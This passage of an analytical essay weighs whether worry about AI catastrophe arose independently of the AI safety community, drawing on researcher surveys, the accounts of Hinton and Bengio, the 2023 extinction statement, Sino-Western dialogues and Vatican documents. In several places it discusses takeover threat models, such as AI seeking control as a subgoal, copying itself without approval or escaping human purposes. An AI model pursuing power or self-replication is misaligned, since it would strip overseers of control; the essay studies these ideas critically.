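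The median may also have stayed flat while many researchers changed their minds, because people asked for a small probability tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, and the middle answer can stay on one of them. Researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they moved the date to 2047. The median risk estimate stayed flat despite progress dramatic enough to move that forecast by 13 years, so the fact that it also stayed flat despite outreach is less significant than it looks. The surveys also sampled different people each time from a fast-growing field, so new arrivals could have offset any change among existing members.

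On other questions, opinion moved towards the AI safety community's. The share of respondents who thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. It reached only 70% in 2023, so most of the change came before ChatGPT and the open letters. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Respondents also came to attach more importance to a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable system may do exactly what it is asked and still produce a result nobody intended. By 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The slow spread of ideas through the research literature would explain this pattern, and so would researchers'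 own experience of systems that were becoming powerful and hard to predict.

Researchers' views about the pace of AI development may have shifted since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The two surveys used different questions, so the wording could explain part of the difference.

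### The dispute over the method

Critics have attacked the survey on four main grounds. Grace answered most of the criticisms in October 2025, some better than others.

The first complaint is about the organisers, AI Impacts, who belong to the AI safety community by any reasonable definition. Coefficient Giving paid for the 2023 survey, and the paper thanks Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, for their help. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. She also doubts that the organisers' names attracted sympathisers. In 2022 she sent some invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, and others with no logo. Each combination of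 logos had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. She admits this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

Her reply addresses the suspicion that the organisers skewed the answers, but the organisers could influence the findings more simply by choosing the questions. A team with other interests might not have asked for the probability of extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the survey on roughly these grounds. They argue that it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that asking for a probability "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among them.

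Response bias could also have made the result too high, since 85% of the researchers contacted never answered and those who fear AI may have been keener to take part. Self-selection can have very large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly adapted version of the extinction question, and the median answer was about 50%. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% partly to the kind of people who attend such events, and partly to changes in wording and the two years of progress in between.

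Grace has several good answers to the objection that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation did not tell people that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95% of those who began it reached the end, so few can have quit over those questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. She also notes that people who had thought little about the subject, and so had no obvious reason to volunteer out of concern about AI, gave the same median answer.

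Her team also compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People in industry responded 61% as often as the average, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these traits had little connection with opinions about AI's outcome. If anything, more responses from Asian researchers would have raised the estimate. Because the comparison used only public information, it can't show whether researchers who didn't respond were less worried about AI than others of the same sex, type of employer and region.

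A small difference of that kind would be enough to move the median. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%, and could be 2% or 3%. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers much the same question in 2019. About one in five of those they contacted took part, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. So the claim that researchers have consistently said 5% holds for AI Impacts' own surveys but not for every survey of the same population. A median of 2% would still mean that most of these researchers put the risk above zero.

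Another objection is that the survey didn't ask about extinction alone. In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. But the direct questions combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and the general one gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace accepts this as a real weakness. She thinks there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, because several wrote about other disasters in their comments. The survey is therefore a poor guide to extinction alone, but this is less of a problem for comparing researchers with the community's leaders, who also gave a single figure for extinction and disempowerment together.

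The last objection is that machine learning researchers have no training in estimating small probabilities. Someone who means "extremely unlikely" may write 5% because it feels small. In one experiment, changing the answer format lowered the public's estimates of the danger by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that a person who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. The objection would also have to account for the many respondents who wrote 10%, 20% or 50%. She adds that if careful thought usually led people to tiny numbers, the respondents who had thought most about the subject should have given the lowest answers, but they gave somewhat higher ones.

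That is a reasonable defence of the claim that respondents meant something well above one in a million. It does not show that they could tell 2% from 10%, and their other forecasts suggest that many couldn't. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave even odds by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the dates are 69 years apart. Grace lists this kind of inconsistency first among the survey's limitations. She claims only that the survey shows people were wrong when they used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk.

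### Other questions, calmer answers

In surveys without a question about the probability of catastrophe, researchers seem much less alarmed. In summer 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects to answer a questionnaire, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The questionnaire included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

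Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). About 5% were most worried about hype. One respondent who feared what people would do with AI wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

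This survey has a lower response rate than Grace's. Grace points out that it is about 4%, measured by the responses analysed. The team also offered no payment, so people with strong views on the ethics of AI may have been more likely to respond. But bias is probably not the main reason the two surveys give such different impressions, because their results are similar where their questions are similar. When Grace's team asked how much concern different scenarios deserved, misinformation ranked first and loss of control was not in the top five.

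A researcher can, without contradiction, put 5% on catastrophe and name misinformation as the greatest worry, since misinformation is already happening and seems certain to continue. Yet someone who sincerely believed there was a 5% chance of human extinction might be expected to worry about little else. Many respondents may have given a probability when asked for one and then thought no more about it. If so, they agree with the community's leaders that catastrophe is possible, but they do not share the concern that makes those leaders devote their careers to preventing it.

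In Grace's survey, too, researchers seemed to keep some distance from other people's concern about AI. In 2023 her team asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent said "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", a total of 55%, compared with 59% in 2022. Yet a majority of researchers in the 2023 survey gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance. The question was about "people" in general, and Grace's team suggests that respondents had the public in mind. Whoever they meant, they do not seem to have simply adopted someone else's opinion.

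Researchers' worries about AI seem to depend a good deal on what they expect it to become. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their respondents thought artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most tasks, was inevitable. Of those respondents, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, and 2% named hype, compared with 10%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about whether AI will ever be powerful enough to cause one.

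Researchers' level of concern may also reflect how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least about these concepts were the least concerned.

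Field takes this to mean that unfamiliarity with the subject lowers people's estimates of the risk. The figures could look this way because the arguments are good and experts who learn them become more worried, because the community's literature spreads a shared mistake to its readers, or because worried people are more likely to read it. Grace's finding that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave 9% instead of 5% is ambiguous in the same way. Separating these explanations would require showing the arguments to experts who had not chosen to read them and recording how many changed their minds.

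### The gap between 5% and 25%

The 2023 survey's question about the next hundred years is the closest to what the community's leaders were asked. Researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14%, while the leaders gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Moving from 5% to 25% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.

None of the 59 leaders gave a probability below 5%, but 42% of researchers did on the general question. Half of the leaders gave 25% or more, compared with one researcher in ten. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, still much closer to their colleagues' answers than to the leaders'.

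Some of the gap comes from timing, since the leaders answered more than two years after the researchers did, and AI advanced a great deal in between. The leaders' question was also not limited to AI. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Selection could account for much of the rest. If the respondents were typical of the roughly 18,500 researchers whom Grace's team could reach, about 1,800 would have put the danger at 25% or more. That is more than the 1,100 or so people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025. A small field that attracts people who are already worried will have a high median estimate even if its members never persuade each other. The surveys can't show whether the community's members have higher estimates because of this selection, because they have studied the subject longer, or because they have spent years among people who agree with them.

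The survey is strong evidence against the claim that only a peculiar subculture could take AI catastrophe seriously. Most of the researchers who answered gave catastrophe a probability that few people would accept for the failure of an aircraft or a bridge, whether or not they had thought much about the subject. If critics are instead objecting to the belief that the chance of catastrophe is as high as one in four, most machine learning researchers appear to agree with them.

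## Leading AI scientists who voiced the concern

Surveys record what machine learning researchers think but not how they came to think it. A few prominent scientists have described how they became concerned, sometimes in enough detail to compare with what they said years earlier. People cite these scientists because they are both famous and alarmed, so their accounts can't show how common the concern is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects it. But the accounts can show whether people able to find a mistake in the argument became concerned without the AI safety community's help.

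### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry about losing control to machines is about half a century older than the AI safety community. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. This is the modern claim about loss of control in outline, though Turing did not predict human extinction or explain why the machines would want control.

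Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to the problem that alignment researchers now study. In *Science* in 1960, he wrote that anyone who starts a machine that acts too fast for people to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Even a machine much less intelligent than its makers could pose this danger if it were fast and had a badly chosen goal. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own.

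In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that became central to the AI safety community's case. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good mentioned control only as a condition, and his paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. James Barrat reports in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention* that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should have read "extinction".

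None of the three could have got the idea from effective altruists or rationalists, which refutes the claim that only those movements could produce it. They are weaker evidence against other versions of the homogeneity charge. All three were men trained in mathematics, and Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, so they are not three independent sources. Fiction may also have contributed. Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a society destroys its machines for fear of being overtaken, and Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. Most of their contemporaries in computing left no such warning. Toronto Life counts Marvin Minsky of MIT as another early prophet of takeover, but in the 1967 sentence it quotes, Minsky predicts only how capable machines will become.

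These writers later influenced the community. Yudkowsky's institute built much of its early case on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, Bostrom quoted Good in *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell draws on Turing and Wiener. So when a scientist today agrees with Bostrom, both may be drawing on the same older source.

### What Hinton changed his mind about

Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He was already pessimistic about controlling AI in 2015. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that he told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting that year that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".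 When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and offered a baby and its mother as the exception.

Hinton gave the same argument, with the same exception, nine years later in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Because he had already made the argument in 2015, ChatGPT can't have given him the idea that a more intelligent machine would be hard to control. He did change his estimate of when such a machine would exist. He told the Nobel interviewer that he had "always thought superintelligence was a long way off" and wished he had worried sooner. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his earlier estimate as up to 50 years and his 2023 estimate as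 5 to 20.

Part of the reason was a failed project of his own. A neural network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, can run on any suitable computer. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) recounts that during his last years at Google, Hinton tried to build the weights into the physical properties of specialised chips, much as a brain builds them into its connections. He expected this to cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts. But nobody would be able to copy the weights, so each machine would have to learn for itself, and its knowledge would be lost with the hardware. He called this approach "mortal computing".

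The comparison between the two kinds of machine convinced him that the digital kind was better at learning. He set out the reasoning in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises:

- A mortal machine can pass on what it knows only by having another machine imitate its outputs, which is slow, as human teaching is.
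- Many digital copies of one model can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned.
- Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training digital networks, works better at large scale than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

He concluded that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". He told Toronto Life that for fifty years he had believed the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future, and then "I suddenly decided I was wrong".

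New AI products also influenced him. Hinton had written to Fox News that its name was "an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. According to Rothman, the answer astonished him, especially when it connected the space before "moron" with the addictive drug OxyContin. In a talk at his own university later in 2023, he attributed his alarm to both the rapid advance of language models and the ability of digital minds to copy themselves and share information, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

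The comparison shows at most that machines may become more intelligent than people. Hinton argues that such machines could be dangerous because a useful AI must be able to set its own subgoals, and "get more control" is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom makes at length in his book. Bostrom also lists copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds. Hinton's experiments gave him his own grounds for believing in those advantages, but they had no bearing on what goals a machine would pursue.

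Hinton also knew people who worked on the problem. Ilya Sutskever, his former student, was about to lead an OpenAI team working on how to control superintelligence. Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who also works at the AI company Anthropic, urged him to speak out, and Hinton has credited Grosse with convincing him that the risk was serious. So Hinton's history mixes all three routes. He reasoned separately about digital learning and reacted to the same new systems as everyone else. People close to the community probably influenced both how seriously he took the danger and his decision to warn the public.

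Hinton was free to reject the idea. He had sold a company to Google for $44 million, did not depend on AI safety grants, and went public although his former media handler at Google warned him that doing so might overshadow his other achievements. He has spent his career resisting majority opinion, and in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* he says he is "very good at ignoring what other people say". He is therefore unlikely to have adopted the belief because others held it, though he could still be wrong. Nick Frosst, who was Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto laboratory and co-founded the AI company Cohere, knows Hinton's arguments well and still thinks that language models can't go rogue.

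Hinton has since passed his concern on to others. In 2023 he had dinner with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, briefed advisers at Downing Street and spoke with Bernie Sanders, though the conversation with Sanders was about disinformation. A politician who has never met Yudkowsky may have heard the argument from Hinton.

### What Bengio had read and what moved him

Bengio's case is easier to date because he wrote about it while it was recent. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood its argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought the danger was far in the future and kept trying to make neural networks reason.

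When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. The new systems undermined these objections, and their improvement seemed to have come mainly from more computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the reasoning they still lacked. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

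In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a 5 April statement quoted in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023), he attributed his decision to "an unexpected acceleration" and said he probably would not have signed a year earlier. Accounts of his change of view differ a little. TIME describes his first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", while his own essay describes a gradual shift over the winter and spring.

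Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why AI that learned by the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it, since computers exchange information far faster than people, who manage about 39 bits per second in speech. He also began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He thanks David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who both work on AI safety, among others, but doesn't say when he talked to them or what about.

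The evidence fits someone who already knew the argument and was alarmed by new systems. If reading Russell had been enough to persuade him, he would have changed course in 2019. But Russell's book had given him a way to interpret the new systems, and the safety literature shaped his conclusion. Russell is only partly an outside source. In 1995, before MIRI existed, his textbook included the question of what would happen if AI research succeeded. But by 2015 The New Yorker was describing him as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI, and his research centre has since received money from Open Philanthropy.

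In a statement reported in *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), Bengio denied any affiliation with the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute and said that he does not identify as an effective altruist. His statement is evidence about his membership and values but not much evidence about influence, and it did not directly answer Brownell's question about how the community's thinking had affected him.

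Asked whom a layperson should believe when he and Bengio disagree with LeCun, Hinton joked, "I would go for the supermajority." He was counting his and Bengio's opinions as separate votes, but they were only partly independent. Bengio had signed the pause letter before the Cambridge lecture, so he was not simply following Hinton, but he adopted part of Hinton's reasoning and both men were reacting to ChatGPT. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than two independent ones. It best supports their shared revision of the timetable, because they know the technology well. ChatGPT's performance was much weaker evidence about whether a future machine would try to take control.

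### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing those of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and other notable figures signed it. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, as Obsolete notes, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories.

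The statement is better evidence than most that people mean the same thing, because it names extinction. But it gives no probability, date or cause. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could one who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. The statement shows that the signatories thought the possibility deserved attention, but not that they shared the community leaders' estimate of 25%.

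How people were recruited to sign it is a greater weakness. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sought signatories by email, and one of his emails went to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico. According to Brownell, the subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic), and Tegmark wrote that debate about the worst risks needed to be made mainstream and legitimate. An invitation like this encourages an information cascade.

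Brena declined. He had signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data, so his first signature did not show agreement about extinction. He thought the idea that AI would wipe out humanity had little basis in science. Richard Sutton, another Canadian pioneer of AI, had refused to sign the pause letter when Bengio approached him. He guessed that nobody asked him about the extinction statement because his answer was obvious. Sutton had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and told Brownell, "I do not see an argument."

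Both organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Brownell that the institute had taken none since 2020 and had no affiliation with effective altruism. Hinton and Bengio had formed their views before the statement appeared, and the list of names adds little evidence beyond their individual histories unless someone also counts those who refused an invitation to sign.

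### Chinese scientists and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expressed concern before the alarm of 2023. He led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuing research on the potential risks of superintelligence. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. The release of ChatGPT cannot explain his earlier interest, but contact with the AI safety community might. By 2020 he was writing papers with researchers from Cambridge's existential-risk centre, which later helped host Hinton's lecture. His case therefore shows that the concern reached a senior Chinese scientist early, but not that he came to it independently.

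Defenders more often cite the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023. Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is another Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, is founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation in Britain, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

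People in the AI safety community did much of the planning for the first meeting. FAR.AI recounts in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that it developed the meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. The two later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. At the time of the meeting, Heide was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism. That same month, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published advice in *International AI safety dialogues* on how to run such events to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI as effectively as possible.

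The money came from more than one source. FAR.AI and Russell's centre have both received grants from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank with wider interests, was a partner in the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Packard is a general charity, so its support suggests that the project appeals to funders outside the community, but its grants came too late to have influenced the early statements.

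Those statements do concern the same danger. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and seeking undue power. Participants at the Venice meeting worked on how to enforce them, IT-Online reported. Yao signed the statements from all three meetings, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. But the participants had accepted invitations to a meeting about reducing AI risk, and they negotiated a common text, so their signatures are more like one joint position than separate findings.

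The Chinese signatories' statements elsewhere are better evidence that they meant it. Zhang and Zeng had signed the extinction statement five months before the first dialogue. In October 2023, Yao and Zhang were among 24 experts, including Hinton and Bengio, who called on AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics. *The Economist* reported in August 2024 that Yao considered AI a greater existential danger than nuclear or biological weapons. Yao and Zhang were therefore probably not just being polite to foreign guests.

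It is harder to establish how Yao and Zhang came to this view. Neither has published an account as detailed as Bengio's, and both spoke out in 2023 or later, when new AI systems and the AI safety community's outreach were affecting scientists at the same time. Yao and Zhang convened the dialogues, so the organisers probably did not convert them there, but earlier influence is possible. The present evidence is not enough to tell whether either of them reached the view independently or was persuaded by the community.

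## Religious leaders

Critics often mention that the AI safety community is mostly secular, and clergy differ from it in this respect. Bishops and pastors reason from premises that few people in the community accept, such as that God made human beings in his own image. If the belief in AI catastrophe came from a secular outlook, religious leaders should be among the last people to share it. Their views are less useful for testing whether the belief is true, because few of them could find a technical mistake in the argument for it. The best-known religious warnings come from the Vatican and from a group of American evangelicals who wrote to President Trump in May 2025.

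### The Vatican's 2025 note

The Vatican's doctrine department and its culture and education department set out the Catholic position in *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph document published on 28 January 2025. Pope Francis had approved the text two weeks earlier.

Only one of those paragraphs, the 101st, in the section on war, raises the possibility that AI could end human life. After repeating Francis's call for a ban on weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention, the departments say that such weapons are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. They write that "some AI researchers" therefore fear an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity. The departments think this danger "demands serious attention", but in the next paragraph they rank it below the "more immediate and pressing concern" that malicious people will misuse AI, and they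 cite past atrocities as a reason to expect such misuse.

This is close to the community's claim but not the same. The departments worry that the technology might "act" in ways that threaten humanity, which could include a machine acting without orders. But the threat they describe involves weapons, while the community argues from instrumental convergence that a system with no military purpose could be just as dangerous.

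The departments also devote one paragraph, the 45th, to loss of control. They write that as AI systems become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish", and they ask how to ensure that the systems work for people and not against them. That is a fair statement of the alignment problem. They also insist in the same paragraph that AI pursues goals that humans have assigned to it, which is compatible with loss of control, as Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes showed.

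The departments report that some people expect a superintelligence that surpasses human intellect, and that others fear this "could one day eclipse the human person". A footnote connects these views with transhumanists, who hope technology will free people from their biological limits, and posthumanists, who think it will change human identity until people are no longer truly human. The departments reject both outlooks for treating the body as an obstacle. Their worry here is about what would become of human nature, rather than whether people would survive.

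Most of the practical guidance is about harms that are already visible. The longest sections, at eight paragraphs each, cover education and human relationships.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Work and the economy | 7 | Replaced or deskilled workers, surveillance, profits for a few large companies |
| War | 6 | Autonomous weapons, an arms race, killing without moral judgement |
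| Truth | 5 | Deepfakes, fabricated content, loss of trust |
| Worship of AI | 4 | People seeking from AI the meaning that only God can give |
| Concentrated power | 1, with shorter passages elsewhere | A few companies manipulating consciences and democracy |
| Loss of control | 1 | Systems that stop serving human purposes |
| Extinction | 1, within the section on war | Machines capable of destruction on a large scale |

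The departments also insist that AI does not think, and that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a commentary for the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, treats this as the first lesson of the note and calls AI a machine that performs tasks. The Vatican's view of what AI is therefore matches that of the experts in Field's survey who see a controllable tool, but the Vatican partly agrees with those who see an agent about what AI may do. These positions are consistent because a chess program can beat human players without understanding anything in the departments' sense.

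### Leo XIV and *Rerum Novarum*

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, made AI a theme of his papacy within days. He signed his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), released on 25 May, gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". *Rerum Novarum* was Leo XIII's response to industrial capitalism. In it he defended workers' rights to earn a living wage and form associations, and defended private property against the socialists. He asked what the owners of the new industries owed to the people who depended on them. Anyone who asks the same question about AI will raise concerns about jobs and monopolies long before extinction.

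*The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, by Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an encyclical with these priorities. Jensen writes that Leo worries about a "culture of power" that degrades human dignity and leaves people at the mercy of algorithms. By his account, Leo also criticises the concentration of AI in a few hands, propaganda made with AI, and "new forms of slavery", which include dangerous and illegal work in mines. Jensen quotes Leo asking for oversight "grounded in participation and subsidiarity", the latter being the principle that large institutions should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make. Pius XI gave subsidiarity its classic form in 1931, in an encyclical for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Leo applies it to AI by asking that communities help oversee the technology.

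Jensen argues that all this departs from the thinking behind existential risk. He blames foundations aligned with effective altruism, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for focusing Washington on a "hypothetical doomsday", and he praises Leo for turning to the harms people already suffer. If Jensen is right, nobody can cite the Pope in support of the community's belief.

However, Jensen draws this contrast himself. Nothing he quotes from the encyclical addresses extinction, superintelligence or machines that escape control. Someone can think monopoly is the more urgent problem without thinking extinction is impossible, as machine learning researchers' answers about misinformation showed. Jensen also misdescribes the view he is attacking when he writes of a "sentient supercomputer", because the argument requires only a capable machine with a badly chosen goal. And the Vatican had said sixteen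 months earlier that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, so it took them more seriously than Jensen does.

His claim about emphasis is stronger. The American bishops appealed to Leo's teaching when they wrote to Congress about AI, and USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* lists the letter's topics as family life, labour, healthcare, education, civic life, warfare, energy and the environment. Loss of control could come up under warfare, but campaigners who count the Catholic Church as an ally against superintelligence have to explain why its bishops did not list it separately.

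### How the Vatican came to the subject

The Church was working on AI well before ChatGPT. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Gregorian University in Rome, helped shape it and advised Pope Francis on AI. Benanti later supported the AI safety community's central demand by signing the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence. But the Rome Call is about matters such as transparency, inclusion and privacy, so it isn't evidence that he was already worried about superintelligence in 2020.

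Church officials have also talked to the technology industry for years at private meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in 2024. These contacts gave the Vatican many chances to hear about catastrophic risk, but also to hear from engineers and executives who thought the idea absurd. They are therefore poor evidence that the AI safety community in particular persuaded church officials.

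The wording of the 2025 note is better evidence. It attributes the fear of existential risk to "some AI researchers", which indicates that the Vatican learned of the danger from specialists rather than working it out from scripture. Those researchers may well have been Hinton and Bengio, whose warnings had been widely reported by then. The Vatican departments would probably have included the paragraph even if the belief were a product of the AI safety community's homogeneity, because such a long survey of AI's dangers could hardly leave out one that famous scientists had publicised. The mention alone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

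Their judgement that the danger deserves serious attention is somewhat stronger evidence. They could have called it science fiction, as Jensen does, and they did not depend on anyone in AI safety for money or standing. They also accepted part of the argument but rejected the idea that machines might truly think, which is one sign that they weighed the claim instead of copying it.

The departments fitted the warning into doctrine much older than the AI safety community. They connected it with the Church's long-standing concern about technologies that make war uncontrollably destructive, and they repeated the Second Vatican Council's 1965 call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". Their account of human intelligence comes from Genesis and Thomas Aquinas. Their criticism of the companies uses Francis's idea of a "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating every problem as one that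 technology can solve. Francis developed this idea in 2015, drawing on Romano Guardini, a priest and philosopher who warned in 1950 that modern people had gained immense power without learning how to use it.

So most of the Vatican's fears about AI are fears it already had about technology in general. This is good evidence that the AI safety community did not cause them, but it also makes them easy to predict, so by Barnett's test they add little weight. Unlike the imaginary church that condemns every invention, though, the Vatican's departments welcome AI in medicine, farming and education, which suggests that they were judging particular uses.

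Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the AI experts who attended when Leo presented his encyclical in person, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main funders of AI safety. But Olah's presence cannot have changed the text, because Leo had signed it ten days earlier. At most, it shows that someone close to the community had become a welcome guest. It does not show whether Anthropic's staff had advised anyone during the drafting.

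### The evangelical letter to Trump

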